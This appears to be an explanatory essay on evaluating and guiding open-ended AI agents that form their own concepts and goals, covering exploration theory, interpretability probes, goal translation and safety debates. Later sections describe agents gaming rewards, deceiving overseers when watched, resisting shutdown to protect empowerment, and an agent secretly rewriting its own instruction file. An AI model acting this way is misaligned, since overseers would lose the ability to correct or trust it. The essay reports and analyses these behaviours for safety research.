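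The agent developed a habit of touching the square ahead before moving, and of not moving if it felt a wall. If there is a wall ahead half the time, moving without checking scores 10 or −10, which averages 0. If the agent touches first, an empty square scores −1 + 10 = 9, while a wall scores 0 for the touch and another 0 for turning towards an empty square. The average is 4.5 for two actions. Nobody had told the agent that touching was a way of perceiving; touching was just an interaction with a small penalty at most that made moving less risky.

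Georgeon and Sakellariou propose seven criteria for judging such agents:

| Criterion | What the tester looks for | Where they report it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective hedonism | More interactions with high values as the agent learns | Grid with walls |
| Hedonistic temperance | Accepting a cost now for a larger gain later | Both experiments |
| Situational categorisation | Different behaviour in different kinds of situation | Grid with walls |
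| Situational disambiguation | Telling apart situations that feel the same at that moment | Grid with walls |
| Graceful readaptation | Adjusting to new situations without forgetting old ones | Neither |
| Active perception | Acting in order to find something out | Both experiments |
| Individuation | Different habits in different runs of the same program | Open space |

The other experiment took place in an open space. The agent had two eyes of one pixel each, which responded only when a blue target appeared, grew, disappeared or was reached. In some runs, the agent learned to walk past the target until the target was out of sight, then turn round, go back a step and turn towards it. In others, it approached in a staircase pattern. When new targets appeared, the agent kept the habit it had learned in that run.

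These criteria, especially individuation, capture differences that a score would miss, since two agents with the same score can have different habits. They are also easier to satisfy than they look. Two badly designed agents that get stuck in different corners would also meet the individuation criterion. Hedonism depends on the values the designer assigns. Georgeon and Sakellariou note that an agent that gets a positive value for turning will learn to spin in place. That agent would do very well on this criterion. They chose the values to produce interesting behaviour, so an agent that earns 15 points when a target appears and 10 when it grows has been given something close to the goal of approaching targets.

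IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* argues that a designer can give a positive value to biting something and finding that it tastes good without listing which things are food, so the agent could discover a food that the designer didn't know about. This leaves part of the ontology to the agent, but someone still has to write the program that decides what tastes good.

The criteria would be more convincing if they came with experiments that an agent could fail. If the agent touches to find something out, it should stop when the tester makes the touch signal random. It should also touch less in a room with few walls. If only one square in twenty is a wall, moving without checking earns an average of 9 per action, compared with about 4.3 for touching first. An agent that kept touching in either case would have a habit that only resembled active perception.

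Georgeon and Sakellariou acknowledge what their agents could not do. The agent from the grid with walls had trouble in open spaces because it could learn sequences but not layouts. The other agent stopped pursuing a target that went behind a wall. A simple task immediately reveals this kind of failure, which a list of general qualities can miss.

### A guarantee for every possible reward

At least in small worlds, a theorist can avoid choosing tasks by proving that an agent's exploration has prepared it for all rewards, instead of testing it on some. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) sets out this approach.

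Their agent explores without a reward from outside, roughly as follows:

1. It picks one state of the world and gives itself a reward only for being there.
2. It learns to visit that state as often as it can, then does the same for every other state.
3. It uses what it has learned to collect data from all over the world, and estimates where each action leads from each state.
4. When somebody later supplies a reward, it calculates a policy from these estimates without exploring any further.

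With high probability, the agent's policy is within a chosen margin ε of the best one, whatever the reward is. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, an agent that knows its reward in advance needs about SAH²/ε² episodes to reach that margin, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that must be ready for any reward needs at least S times as many, or about S²AH²/ε².

The extra factor of S makes sense because an agent with a known reward needs to estimate only how good each action is. To be ready for any reward, it needs to know where each action leads, which could be any of S states. Suppose the arm distinguishes 100 positions of the can, has 4 ways of pushing it and makes 10 pushes per episode, with an allowed shortfall of 0.5. The formulas give 160,000 episodes for a known reward and 16 million for any reward. These aren't forecasts, because the formulas omit constants, but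 the ratio shows how much more experience the agent needs to prepare for any reward.

Later methods reduced the amount of exploration needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) proposes an agent that tries to reduce its error about the value of any policy under any reward, rather than targeting one state at a time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes further improvements and a related setting in which the later reward is one of N candidates. The exploration needed then grows with the logarithm of N, so going from a thousand candidate tasks to a million only doubles it. In a world with very many states, preparing for a long list of tasks may therefore take much less exploration than preparing for every possible task.

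These results still depend on the tester's concepts, even though the tester sets no goals. The basic proof assumes a finite list of states and an agent that always knows which one it is in. A camera with only 20 black-or-white pixels can produce about a million images, so if each image is a state, S² is about a trillion. Some versions replace the list of states with a smaller set of features, but someone has to supply suitable ones. The guarantee for "any reward" covers only rewards that depend on the listed states. If the list contains the can's position but not its colour, the guarantee doesn't cover sorting cans by colour.

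An agent that forms its own ontology could in principle use its own list of states. But the guarantee would then cover only tasks that can be described with that list, and an agent that distinguished just two states could easily prepare for all of them.

### How can an agent tell a better representation from a different one?

An agent that can change its own representation faces much the same problem when it judges those changes. It can check a belief such as "the can is behind the box" by reaching behind the box, but it is less clear how it could check the decision to describe the world in terms of cans.

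Prediction error alone is not an adequate test, because an agent can reduce it by representing less. Suppose the arm predicts the can's position and the brightness of a flickering lamp, and then adopts a representation that leaves out the lamp. Its average error falls, though it predicts the can no better than before. If it represented every situation in the same way, its predictions would be perfect. Similarly, Windridge (2015) argues in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning* that if saving effort were the only criterion, merging more perceptions into one would always be an improvement.

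Windridge adds that the agent must still be able to perceive whether its intended actions have worked. However compact the new representation is, it fails this requirement if putting the ball in the cup looks the same as dropping it beside the cup.

An agent that changes how it divides up the world may also not know whether the things it now distinguishes are the same as before, or even whether there are as many of them. Windridge imagines an agent that merges colour and shape into a single property, with one colour allowed for each shape. A red cube and a blue cube would become one kind of thing, and the agent would mix up everything it had learned about either.

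Windridge and Thill, in *Representational fluidity in embodied (artificial) cognition*, argue that a change of representation has to be falsifiable, meaning that some experience could show it to be a mistake. Their solution is to add new concepts on top of old ones without discarding the old ones, and to pair each new concept with a new action. They use the concept of a container as an example. For the robot arm, it might go like this:

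1. The arm already represents solid objects and can detect contact with them. It assumes that two objects cannot be in the same place.
2. By chance it drops a ball into a cup, which breaks this rule.
3. It proposes a new kind of object, "container", together with a new action, "put something into a container".
4. It tests particular cases by trying to put things into the cup, the bin and the bottle.
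5. It tests the concept itself by checking whether dividing objects into containers and other things gives a shorter description of what it can do.

The last step can fail even if the arm is right about every cup. Suppose there are 30 large objects and 5 small ones. Without the concept, the arm needs 150 entries to record whether each small object fits into each large one. If every small object fits into every container, the arm can replace those entries with 30 labels and one rule. But if the cup is the only container, the arm can note five exceptions to its old rule, so it should drop the concept rather than store 30 labels.

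The same reasoning can justify a change from pixels to objects. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states. If the scene always consists of three objects that can each be in 100 places, it has only a million possible states. An agent can discover the objects by noticing that some patches of pixels keep their pattern when they move.

Because the lower level remains, the arm can still treat the cup as a solid object with edges it can touch, and so keep track of which object is which while the higher-level description changes. The lowest level, the agent's own motor commands, has to stay fixed. The arm's prediction of what "turn left" achieves may be wrong, but it has to take as given that it sent the command, because it can test its representation only by sending commands and observing the results. If its left and right commands were swapped, it could not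 distinguish this from the world becoming a mirror image.

The argument is persuasive as a rule for checking concepts, but Windridge also makes the stronger claim that a brain that only watched the world through a camera would not divide it into objects. V-JEPA, the network that learned from video alone and showed more "surprise" when objects vanished, is evidence against that claim, although it may not represent objects separately. Watching may be enough to form a concept, though acting is still the best way to test it.

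A concept's usefulness also depends on what the agent can do at the time. An arm that cannot pour has no reason to distinguish a full cup from an empty one, but it may need that distinction once it learns to pour. If the agent keeps the lower level, the information is still available for forming the concept later.

Easy goals are a problem here too. Windridge and Thill's agent stops revising its concepts when every action it thinks possible turns out to be possible. An agent that proposes very few actions will reach that point quickly. To guard against this, the agent could keep its old representation for a while and compare it with the new one, using the same record of commands and raw signals and the goals it set before the change. If the new representation describes the can more briefly but the arm now fails at goals it used to achieve, the change was probably a mistake. If the arm does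 as well on the old goals and can also fill the cup, that is better evidence of improvement than a fall in the agent's own prediction error.

### Which tests work best together?

The best single source of evidence is probably a set of tasks revealed after the agent has explored, with fresh copies that have not explored for comparison. Without the copies, a tester cannot separate what the agent learned from what its designers or its pretraining provided. The tasks should come from several people who have not seen the agent and who disagree about what matters. For instance, one person might record the positions of things and another which way they face. The designers should fix all the agent's settings before they see any results.

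This would still miss skills that no tester thought of. People can look for those by spending time with the agent, setting it goals and following up whatever it seems good at. This search is subjective, but in 2016 Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued that subjective judgement has a legitimate role in evaluating systems whose output nobody can predict. However, anyone who watches a hundred behaviours will find a few that look clever by accident. A second person should therefore turn each discovery into a definite goal and test the agent on it in new trials, with distracting objects in the scene and fresh copies of the agent for comparison.

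Testers can check whether a skill depends on a particular piece of knowledge by removing that knowledge and seeing what the agent can no longer do, as the island study did by deleting notes. This is harder when the knowledge is spread through a network, so researchers have to examine the network's internal states instead.

Agents can also supply part of the test for each other. Suppose the two arms from the start of this discussion exchange goals:

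| | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| The first arm's goals (moving the gripper) | 99% | 95% |
| The second arm's goals (balancing the can) | 2% | 40% |

When tested on its own goals, the first arm looked more than twice as good. Swapping goals shows that the second arm can do nearly everything the first can, and something else too. No person had to decide that balancing cans was worth doing, but someone had to decide to count the two lists of goals equally.

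An exchange like this works only if one agent can express its goals in a form the other can use. A picture of the can on the bin may be enough. But if a goal depends on a distinction that only one agent makes, a picture may not show the other agent or the people running the test what counts as success.

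## Can people read and guide concepts and goals they did not choose?

If a robot arm has spent a month forming its own concepts and goals, its owner may want to know what it is trying to do with a can, and may want it to do something else. Finding out what the arm is trying to do and redirecting it are both fairly easy when designers supply the concepts and goals, because anyone can read the list of objects and the reward in the program. When the arm has formed its own, the owner has to infer them from its behaviour or its internal activity.

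### Whose description is it?

In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) warned that people tend to mistake their own description of a robot's behaviour for something inside the robot. One of his examples is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that drew people standing in a garden. Viewers see depth in the drawings, but the program had no mental picture of the scene and mostly followed simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough space for the next figure.

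Clancey separates the designer's ideas about the world, the machine's changing relation to its surroundings, and the observer's account of the patterns in its behaviour. These can differ even when the program contains representations. Philip Agre's program played a video game in which the player kicks ice cubes at bees. It used descriptions tied to what it was doing, such as "the cube I just kicked", instead of a map listing every cube.

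Suppose the robot arm drops the can into the bin every evening. Its owner might call this tidying, but the arm might be trying to produce a clang or get a clear view of the table. All three descriptions fit equally well until somebody changes something in the kitchen. If the owner lines the bin with cloth, which muffles the clang, and the arm stops dropping the can there, it was probably trying to produce the sound.

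Clancey goes further and argues that no description of a representation is objective, because it always depends on somebody's viewpoint and purposes. This may be right, but for most practical purposes the owner only needs a description that still predicts what the arm will do after the kitchen changes.

The robots Clancey discussed all had their designers' ontologies built in, and he thought that in a strict sense they never perceived anything, because they never formed "new ways of seeing the world". An agent that forms its own concepts is harder to interpret, because even its designer has to guess what they are.

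### Probes and interventions

Researchers can also examine an agent's internal activity by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the world from that activity. For the arm, they might record its network's activity at 5,000 moments, label each recording by whether the can was in the bin, train the probe on 4,000 of them and test it on the rest. If the probe is right 97 per cent of the time when guessing would give 50, the activity contains information about whether the can is in the bin.

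However, a probe may find information that the agent does not use. The camera image contains the same information, and a complicated probe could work it out from image-like activity without using the agent's concepts. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and often compare the results with those from an untrained network. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, which is a serious limitation when the agent may have concepts nobody has thought of.

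Intervening provides stronger evidence. If a pattern of activity represents the can being in the bin, then adding that pattern while the can is on the table should make the arm behave as though the can were in the bin. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Their probes recovered the contents of each square from the network's activity. When they changed that activity to represent a piece as the opposite colour, the network mostly predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

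Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked if they classified pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network represented the board relative to the player about to move, much as Agre's program represented ice cubes relative to its own activity. The first researchers had found the same information, but they needed more complex probes because they had looked for it in their own frame of reference.

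An intervention doesn't settle what a concept means, though. Suppose raising one internal number makes the arm pull the can back from the edge of the table. The number affects the arm's behaviour, but it could stand for "the can is near the edge", "something is near the edge" or "I am about to lose something I can push". Repeating the test with the bottle would help distinguish these. A large enough change can also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and what it does then may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

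### How much can researchers read so far?

Most of this research now concerns language models, and it is far from complete. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind, a leading group, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now prefers work it can test on current models, using measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being evaluated, in which adding a pattern to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods.

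These methods may work less well for agents that start from uninterpreted signals. A language model learned its concepts largely from human writing, so words probably exist for many of them. The island agents even kept their knowledge in text files that the researchers could read and edit. An agent that has learned only from 29 unlabelled sensors might rely on a quantity that has no name in any language. Researchers could still discover what raises and lowers it, but any description of it would have to be long or inaccurate.

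### Translating between two ontologies

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this translation problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the video would notice nothing wrong, but the system's model might include the theft because it predicts the effects of everything that happens in the vault.

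The aim is to train a "reporter", an additional network that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on questions they can answer themselves, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit their answers:

- a direct translator, which finds out what the system's model implies about the diamond and reports it;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

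Suppose people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly. Both reporters then get a perfect score, but if a thief later fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people answered 10 of the training questions incorrectly, the simulator would score 1,000 and the translator 990, so training would favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. More data of the same kind doesn't help, as with the untested small blue objects.

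Christiano and colleagues proposed training methods and then tried to imagine a situation in which each would fail. One idea is to prefer the simpler reporter. This works if the system's model contains something close to a diamond, since the reporter only has to find it. But if the system represents the vault in very different terms, translating them could be more complicated than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of connecting such a model to human concepts ontology identification. They did not find a method that worked in every case they could imagine.

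An agent that forms its own concepts makes this case more likely. If the arm represents only surfaces it can grip, it may no longer represent a flattened can as a distinct object. People then can't read the answer to "Is the can still on the table?" directly from the arm's ontology.

If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, large networks will converge on similar descriptions of the world, which should make translation easier. The Othello network supports this to some extent, since its description of the board differed from the researchers' mainly in point of view. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when the descriptions differ a lot, and a few encouraging examples do not provide one.

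### What happens to a goal when the agent changes its model?

Even a perfect translation can become outdated, because an agent that keeps learning may replace the concepts used to state its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving it unable to calculate how well it is doing.

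One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by sensor signals, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people usually care about what happens in the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead. A robot arm rewarded for images of a tidy table could put a photograph of one in front of its camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes a similar view and proposes defining goals over a world model that the agent learns, but notes that this still requires some assumptions about the environment.

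De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and each gives the probability of every next state after every action and of every sensor reading in every state. The agent looks for a mapping φ, which gives the probability that a state s in the new model corresponds to each state o in the old one. The value of the new state is then

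U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

To find φ, the agent also looks for a second mapping in the opposite direction. It adjusts both mappings until it can translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the first model would make. This has to work starting from either model, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings also have to match.

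De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The program started from random mappings ten times and found several different solutions. In the best one, each end corresponds to the same end as before, but the new middle position corresponds about equally to the old positions 2 and 3.

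De Blanc's agent has the goal of standing at the right end. The last two columns of this table apply his mapping to two other goals:

| New position | Corresponding old position | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old position 3 | Value if old position 3 is good (+1) and 2 is bad (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | −0.007 |
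| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the goal is the right end, the method gives the answer most people would expect. If the goal is old position 3, the agent will go to new position 4, which is correct if the designer chose position 3 because it was one step from the right end, where there might be a socket. But if the designer chose it because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should go to new position 3. The original goal didn't distinguish between these because, in a corridor of four positions, they were the same place.

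The last column is more worrying. If old position 2 had a wet floor and old position 3 had the socket, the translated goal gives the new middle position a value of almost exactly zero. That position might actually have the wet floor, the socket, or neither. Averaging treats uncertainty about what the designer meant as if it were uncertainty about a random outcome, and the formula gives the agent no reason to ask the designer.

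The method also uses only the structure of the two models, so it can lose distinctions that matter to people but don't affect the agent's sensors. Suppose the old model has separate states for "this is Anna's can" and "this is Ben's can", but both produce the same readings and respond to actions the same way. Swapping them wouldn't change how well the models match, so the agent couldn't carry over the goal of returning Anna's can.

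The evidence that changes the agent's model may also suggest how to translate its goal. If the agent finds the extra position by noticing a doorway just before the socket, it can tell which positions are the old ones. Adding new concepts on top of old ones, as Windridge and Thill do, would also help, because the agent could still evaluate the goal in its original terms. De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The example shows that a precise goal in one model can be ambiguous in a better one, even when the worlds differ by a single position.

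### Purposes, needs and missions

An owner can also guide an agent by giving it a general purpose and letting it find suitable goals in each place. Baldassarre and colleagues propose a framework for this. For example, if the purpose is to sort fruit into containers, the goals in one kitchen could be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

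The robot has its own purposes, which are either needs or missions. The designer builds in needs, such as keeping the battery charged, avoiding damage or learning about new objects. The robot acquires missions while working, usually from its users. It then turns each purpose into specific goals for the place it is in. Baldassarre and colleagues count a robot as aligned if its goals and the person's goals refer to the same states of the world, even if the robot and the person represent those states differently.

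Their framework divides the work into four problems:

1. **Arbitration.** The robot has to decide between purposes that conflict.
2. **Alignment.** Its missions have to correspond to what people want.
3. **Grounding.** It has to work out which states would satisfy a purpose in a particular kitchen.
4. **Competence.** It has to learn how to bring those states about.

To align a robot with a purpose, a person can describe the purpose in words or show the robot examples, but both can be ambiguous. If the examples are bananas in a yellow bowl and red apples in a red one, the robot could learn to sort by kind or by colour. Testing it with a green apple would show which rule it learned, but somebody has to think of that test.

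It also matters whether the user wants one result or the ability to get many. Suppose 20 arrangements satisfy a purpose, and the robot can produce each of 10 of them 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 never. That is fine for a user who just wants the fruit sorted. A user who plans to ask for particular arrangements later would care about the average success rate across all 20, which is 45 per cent. The second case is closer to open-ended learning, where the robot practises before it knows the task.

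Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate arbitration between goals with a hypothetical robot that visits a person during the day and also needs to recharge. The user gives visiting a priority of 10, while recharging has a built-in priority of 2. The robot multiplies each priority by how useful the result would be at that moment. When the usefulness of a visit is 1, the robot recharges only if the usefulness of charging is above 5, so it risks running out of power. It also sometimes disturbs the person at night. The user lowers the priority of visits to 5 and gives night-time visits a negative value. The first change halves the threshold for recharging to 2.5. The robot then recharges in time and lets the person sleep.

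The user can correct a mistake only after seeing it. This is acceptable when the mistake leads to a flat battery or a bad night's sleep. But Baldassarre and colleagues also mention robots that search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room, and some of that damage would be done before anyone could adjust the robot's priorities.

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested one part of the framework in simulation. An arm stood on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. It received a spoken purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A vision program listed the objects in the scene, and a language model chose the relevant ones. The arm then started near a relevant object and explored with a reward made up of three equal parts:

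- one for situations in which several learned predictors disagreed about what would happen next;
- one for having the gripper within 15 centimetres of the chosen object;
- one for having lifted that object by at least 5 centimetres.

The arm also practised reaching goals it took from images it had collected, so spending more time with the blue cube gave it more goals involving the blue cube.

Afterwards, the researchers set the arm 24 goals, including pushing the blue or green cube to a target and placing it in the correct box. With a purpose, the arm did considerably better on goals involving the chosen cube than it did with LEXA, the exploration method this approach was based on, or with a version of another method, ALAN. It learned to pick up and place the chosen cube, which it hardly started to learn with the other two methods. It did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube.

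This is good evidence that a purpose can direct exploration while leaving the agent to find its own goals. But the rewards for approaching and lifting account for an unknown share of the improvement, because none of the comparisons gave LEXA the same rewards for all the cubes. Each purpose had only three training runs, and Cartoni and colleagues had to write their own version of ALAN because its code wasn't available. The arm also relied on a vision program that already recognised the objects, so the researchers made it easier to guide by giving it some of the human concepts that open-ended learning tries to do without.

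### Can user feedback keep rewards on track?

Silver and Sutton rely on a similar correction for agents that learn from experience. The user's satisfaction would gradually change the reward. People wouldn't have to judge every action, because the agent would learn from many measurements and the network that computes its reward would need only a little feedback.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind but thinks the plan to control them would fail. His simplest objection is that an agent can increase a measurement without producing what the user wants. If the reward for improving someone's fitness depends on a step counter, the agent could attach the counter to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise.

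Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would complain about the paint shaker, and the reward would then change. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. Researchers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if necessary, and change the reward or the environment. He expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle. Such an agent could behave well while people were watching and make itself hard to switch off before doing anything they would object to.

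His other objection applies even to a perfect reward. Many reinforcement learning agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about plans unlike any they have tried. Byrnes compares this with a person whose learned values lead them to avoid an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding. Some people also take medicine that blocks the pleasure. This is probably the right choice for the person, but an agent that edits its own reward to suit its current values would be very difficult for a designer to correct. If the agent's plan is to change its reward or copy itself elsewhere, updating its estimate afterward is too late.

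Byrnes doesn't expect kindness to appear by itself either. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and language models pick up many human habits from text. An agent that learns only from rewards such as step counts has neither, so he expects it to cooperate only when that serves its goals. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds that such agents' rewards will be written in code rather than ordinary language, which makes it harder to express what people mean.

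Byrnes's argument is strongest for agents that can anticipate and influence their own correction. None of the robots in the experiments above is close to being able to do this, and Byrnes offers no experiment showing at what point an agent would start to. His prediction that such an agent would almost certainly deceive people also seems too confident, given how little anyone knows about what drives it would learn. But Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on user feedback continuing to work as agents become much more capable, and they only sketch how it would, so Byrnes is right that this problem is unsolved.

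His contrast with language models has also weakened since April 2025. He thought then that their abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining, but newer models such as GPT-6 Astra also get some of their abilities from reinforcement learning. The more such models learn from the results of their own actions, the more his argument applies to them.

### Are agents with fewer supplied goals safer?

An agent without a task might avoid some of these problems, because its designer doesn't write a reward for steps and so can't write a bad one. An agent that follows learning progress also stops pursuing a goal once it has mastered it, so it has less incentive than a task-driven agent to pursue one outcome to an extreme.

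But the designer still writes the formula for the agent's curiosity, and that can be wrong too. An arm that has mastered cans might find that each kind of glass breaks differently, so breaking glasses would bring it a lot of learning progress. It could then start breaking them without being told to, since nobody gave it a reason not to. Empowerment has a more direct problem, because a switched-off arm can produce only one outcome and so has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the arm planned far enough ahead and its model included the off switch, it would have a reason to keep people away from the switch.

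Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that such systems are also unpredictable by definition. They call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable. It is novel if someone who stopped observing the system today would eventually find its later behaviour harder to predict, and learnable if someone who kept observing would predict it better. When an agent has a fixed reward, people at least know that it is more likely to do things that earn a lot of reward, but they have no such guide for an open-ended agent.

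A single safety test before release is therefore not enough, because an agent that behaves safely in its first month may not do so in its twelfth. But the definition doesn't imply that people must lose track of the agent. Suppose an owner who watched the arm only in January can predict 80 per cent of its actions in February but only 20 per cent in December. An owner who watched until November might predict 75 per cent of its December actions. So the definition is a better argument for monitoring the agent continuously than for not building it.

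Reproducing a problem may be harder, because an open-ended agent's behaviour depends on a long history of its own choices. Sheth and colleagues point out that small early differences can lead to very different results. If the arm starts hiding cans in November, running the same program again may produce an arm that never hides them. Testers could save copies of the agent and restart from the October copy, but they would also need to return the kitchen to its October state.

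Sheth and colleagues describe two incidents involving OpenClaw, a language-model agent that works on a user's computer. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after it had lost an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation. It was still pursuing a task, so this is evidence of unreliable memory more than of self-chosen goals. In the other, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. This is closer to the problem of an agent that revises its own goals, although the instructions were in plain text and someone could have read them the morning after the job first ran.

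Sheth and colleagues also consider the view that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate without outside control, but reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last elsewhere. They acknowledge that open-ended methods can help with safety by finding unusual ways to make other systems fail. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) are much more enthusiastic about open-ended systems, but they also treat solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for a system worth building.

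Supplying fewer goals removes one source of error but makes several others harder to find. People can compare a badly chosen written task with what they wanted, but they first have to discover a goal that the agent invented, which may rely on concepts that only the agent uses. This hardly matters for a simulated arm with three cubes. For an agent with access to somebody's home or email, having no written goal seems riskier than having a mediocre one, at least until people can read the agent's own goals more reliably.

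Designers can limit what an agent is able to do without understanding why it does it. For a robot arm in a kitchen, they can cap its force, lock a cupboard, and run the riskier experiments in simulation. These limits work whether or not people have names for the arm's concepts. Sheth and colleagues suggest similar limits, including a cap on how much an agent's products may change from one step to the next, so that people have time to check them. They argue that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximized at once. The kitchen arm shows one such tradeoff, since a ban on touching glasses would keep it from breaking them but also from learning to put them away.
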